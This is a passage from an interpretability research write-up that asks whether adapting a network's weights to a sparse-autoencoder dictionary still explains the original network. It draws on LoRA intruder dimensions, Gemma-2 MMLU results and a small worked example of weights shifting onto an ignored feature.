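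Training was also short. Karvonen's KL-only fine-tuning was short too and also started from a finished local dictionary, but it gave a worse reconstruction than training on both losses. A good starting point and a short run may therefore not be enough to prevent worse reconstruction when the dictionary itself can change. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments measured different things.

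The low rank of the changes is a third candidate, since it limits how many new directions each weight matrix can read or write, though not how large the changes can be. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the main directions that weight matrices amplify before and after fine-tuning, and found that low-rank adaptation often added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones. In LLaMA2-7B, these "intruder dimensions" appeared at ranks up to at least 256, while fine-tuning all the weights almost never produced them. Their number grew with the amount of fine-tuning data before levelling off.

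Shuttleworth and colleagues taught models new tasks such as coding and mathematics, whereas Chen and colleagues tried to restore a model's existing behaviour, which may need milder changes. Measuring the activation distances over a much longer run, and with all the weights trainable, would show how much the short training and low rank affected those distances.

### Which network is being explained?

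Adapting the network to the dictionary means that the explanation describes a different network. Karvonen raises this objection, which also applies to the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, and notes that many interpretability workflows need the original model.

When adapters also go before the dictionary, the objection applies to the latents themselves. With adapters on all layers of Gemma-2-2B, the same frozen dictionary's score on sparse probing with single latents rose from 0.732 to 0.760. This test depends only on how strongly the latents fire, so the score could change only because the dictionary's input activations had changed. The latents may be easier to use, but they describe the adapted network's activations at layer 12, not the original network's.

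Chen and colleagues' reply is that changing the model is a legitimate way to make it more interpretable. In their words, improving interpretability "is not limited to post-hoc SAE training". They also checked that the adapters did no general harm, by removing the dictionary and running the adapted models on standard benchmarks. These are the percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

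| Model | Original | Adapted, no dictionary | Original with dictionary | Adapted with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 68.8 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 71.3 |

Without the dictionary, the adapted models do about as well as the originals, apart from a small drop for the 9B model. This is mild evidence that the adapted layers don't rely on peculiarities of the reconstructions, because if they did, they should do badly when they receive ordinary activations again.

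But a multiple-choice score would miss many such changes. In the two-unit network with the weight of 1.25, removing the dictionary restores u to 2, which makes the output 2.5. The probability is then 0.924 instead of 0.881, but the most likely token is still the same. The KL divergence between the original network and the adapted one without its dictionary would be a more sensitive check.

The reply is strongest when someone is willing to use the adapted model in place of the original, because the explanation is then about the model people run, and its difference from the original matters little. But the adapted model with the dictionary in place only approximates the one without it, scoring 45.8% compared with 50.0% in the 2B case.

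The reply doesn't help someone who wants to know why an existing model behaved as it did, for example after an unexpected failure. Fine-tuning the dictionary seems the better choice for them, since it leaves the network unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen found that it improved the predictions slightly more than adapters on all layers did, and clearly more than adapters placed only after the dictionary.

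Splicing in several dictionaries at once would let researchers trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another, but the errors build up quickly. With seven dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy rose to 7.83, and adaptation brought it down to 2.78. Such a large reduction makes it more important to know what the weights have learned than it was with a single dictionary. The activation-distance test covered only one dictionary, so it doesn't show whether activations also stay close with several.

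### Similar activations under changed weights

An exact match just after the dictionary guarantees a match everywhere afterwards only if the weights are frozen, so that each block is the same function in both networks. Once a block has adapters, it adds g(a) + δ(a) to the stream instead of g(a), where δ is the change due to the new weights. Even if the two networks enter the block with the same stream a, they leave it with a difference of

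$$\big(a+g(a)+\delta(a)\big)-\big(a+g(a)\big)=\delta(a)$$

If the streams match at every layer, δ(a) is zero for the activations in the test. It may not be zero for other activations, including those a researcher creates by removing a component.

A small example shows how training on the output can produce this. Suppose a layer holds two numbers that are always equal, h = (2, 2), and the next layer computes

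$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1h_1+w_2h_2)$$

The original weights are (1, 0), so the network uses only h₁ and gets u = 2. A dictionary reconstructs the activation as (1, 2), which gives u = 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the input, so gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2) until u returns to 2. The weights are then (1.2, 0.4), and u = 1.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.

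The repair is perfect by the activation-distance test, because it reduces the error in u from 1 to 0. But the adapted network depends on h₂, which the original ignores. If we set h₂ to zero in both, u stays at 2 in the original and drops to 1.2 in the adapted network. With u as the first token's relative score, that token's probability is 0.881 in the original and 0.769 in the adapted network. The change in the weights, (0.2, 0.4), has rank one, so even the strictest rank limit allows it.

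Braun, Grant and Saxe show that the problem is general. Their analysis covers networks with the same function but different hidden activations, as well as networks with similar activations but different functions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the predictions are also similar, which rules out the more extreme cases but not a shift like the one from h₁ to h₂.

Keeping the original weights doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is faithful to the network's mechanisms either. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) splices dictionaries into frozen models and uses the result to bound the original model's prediction error, but it explicitly defines faithfulness only in terms of predictions. Fidelity to the weights is a separate requirement in methods that split up a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) requires parts that sum to the original parameters, and points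 out that such parts could still be unrelated to the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by letting an adversary choose which unimportant parts to remove.

The test of removing the same later components from both networks would also work for an adapted network. The control would be the network with the same dictionary but no adapters. If adaptation brought both the predictions and the effects of these removals closer to the original network's, that would be much better evidence that the later layers still work in the same way than the activation distances are.
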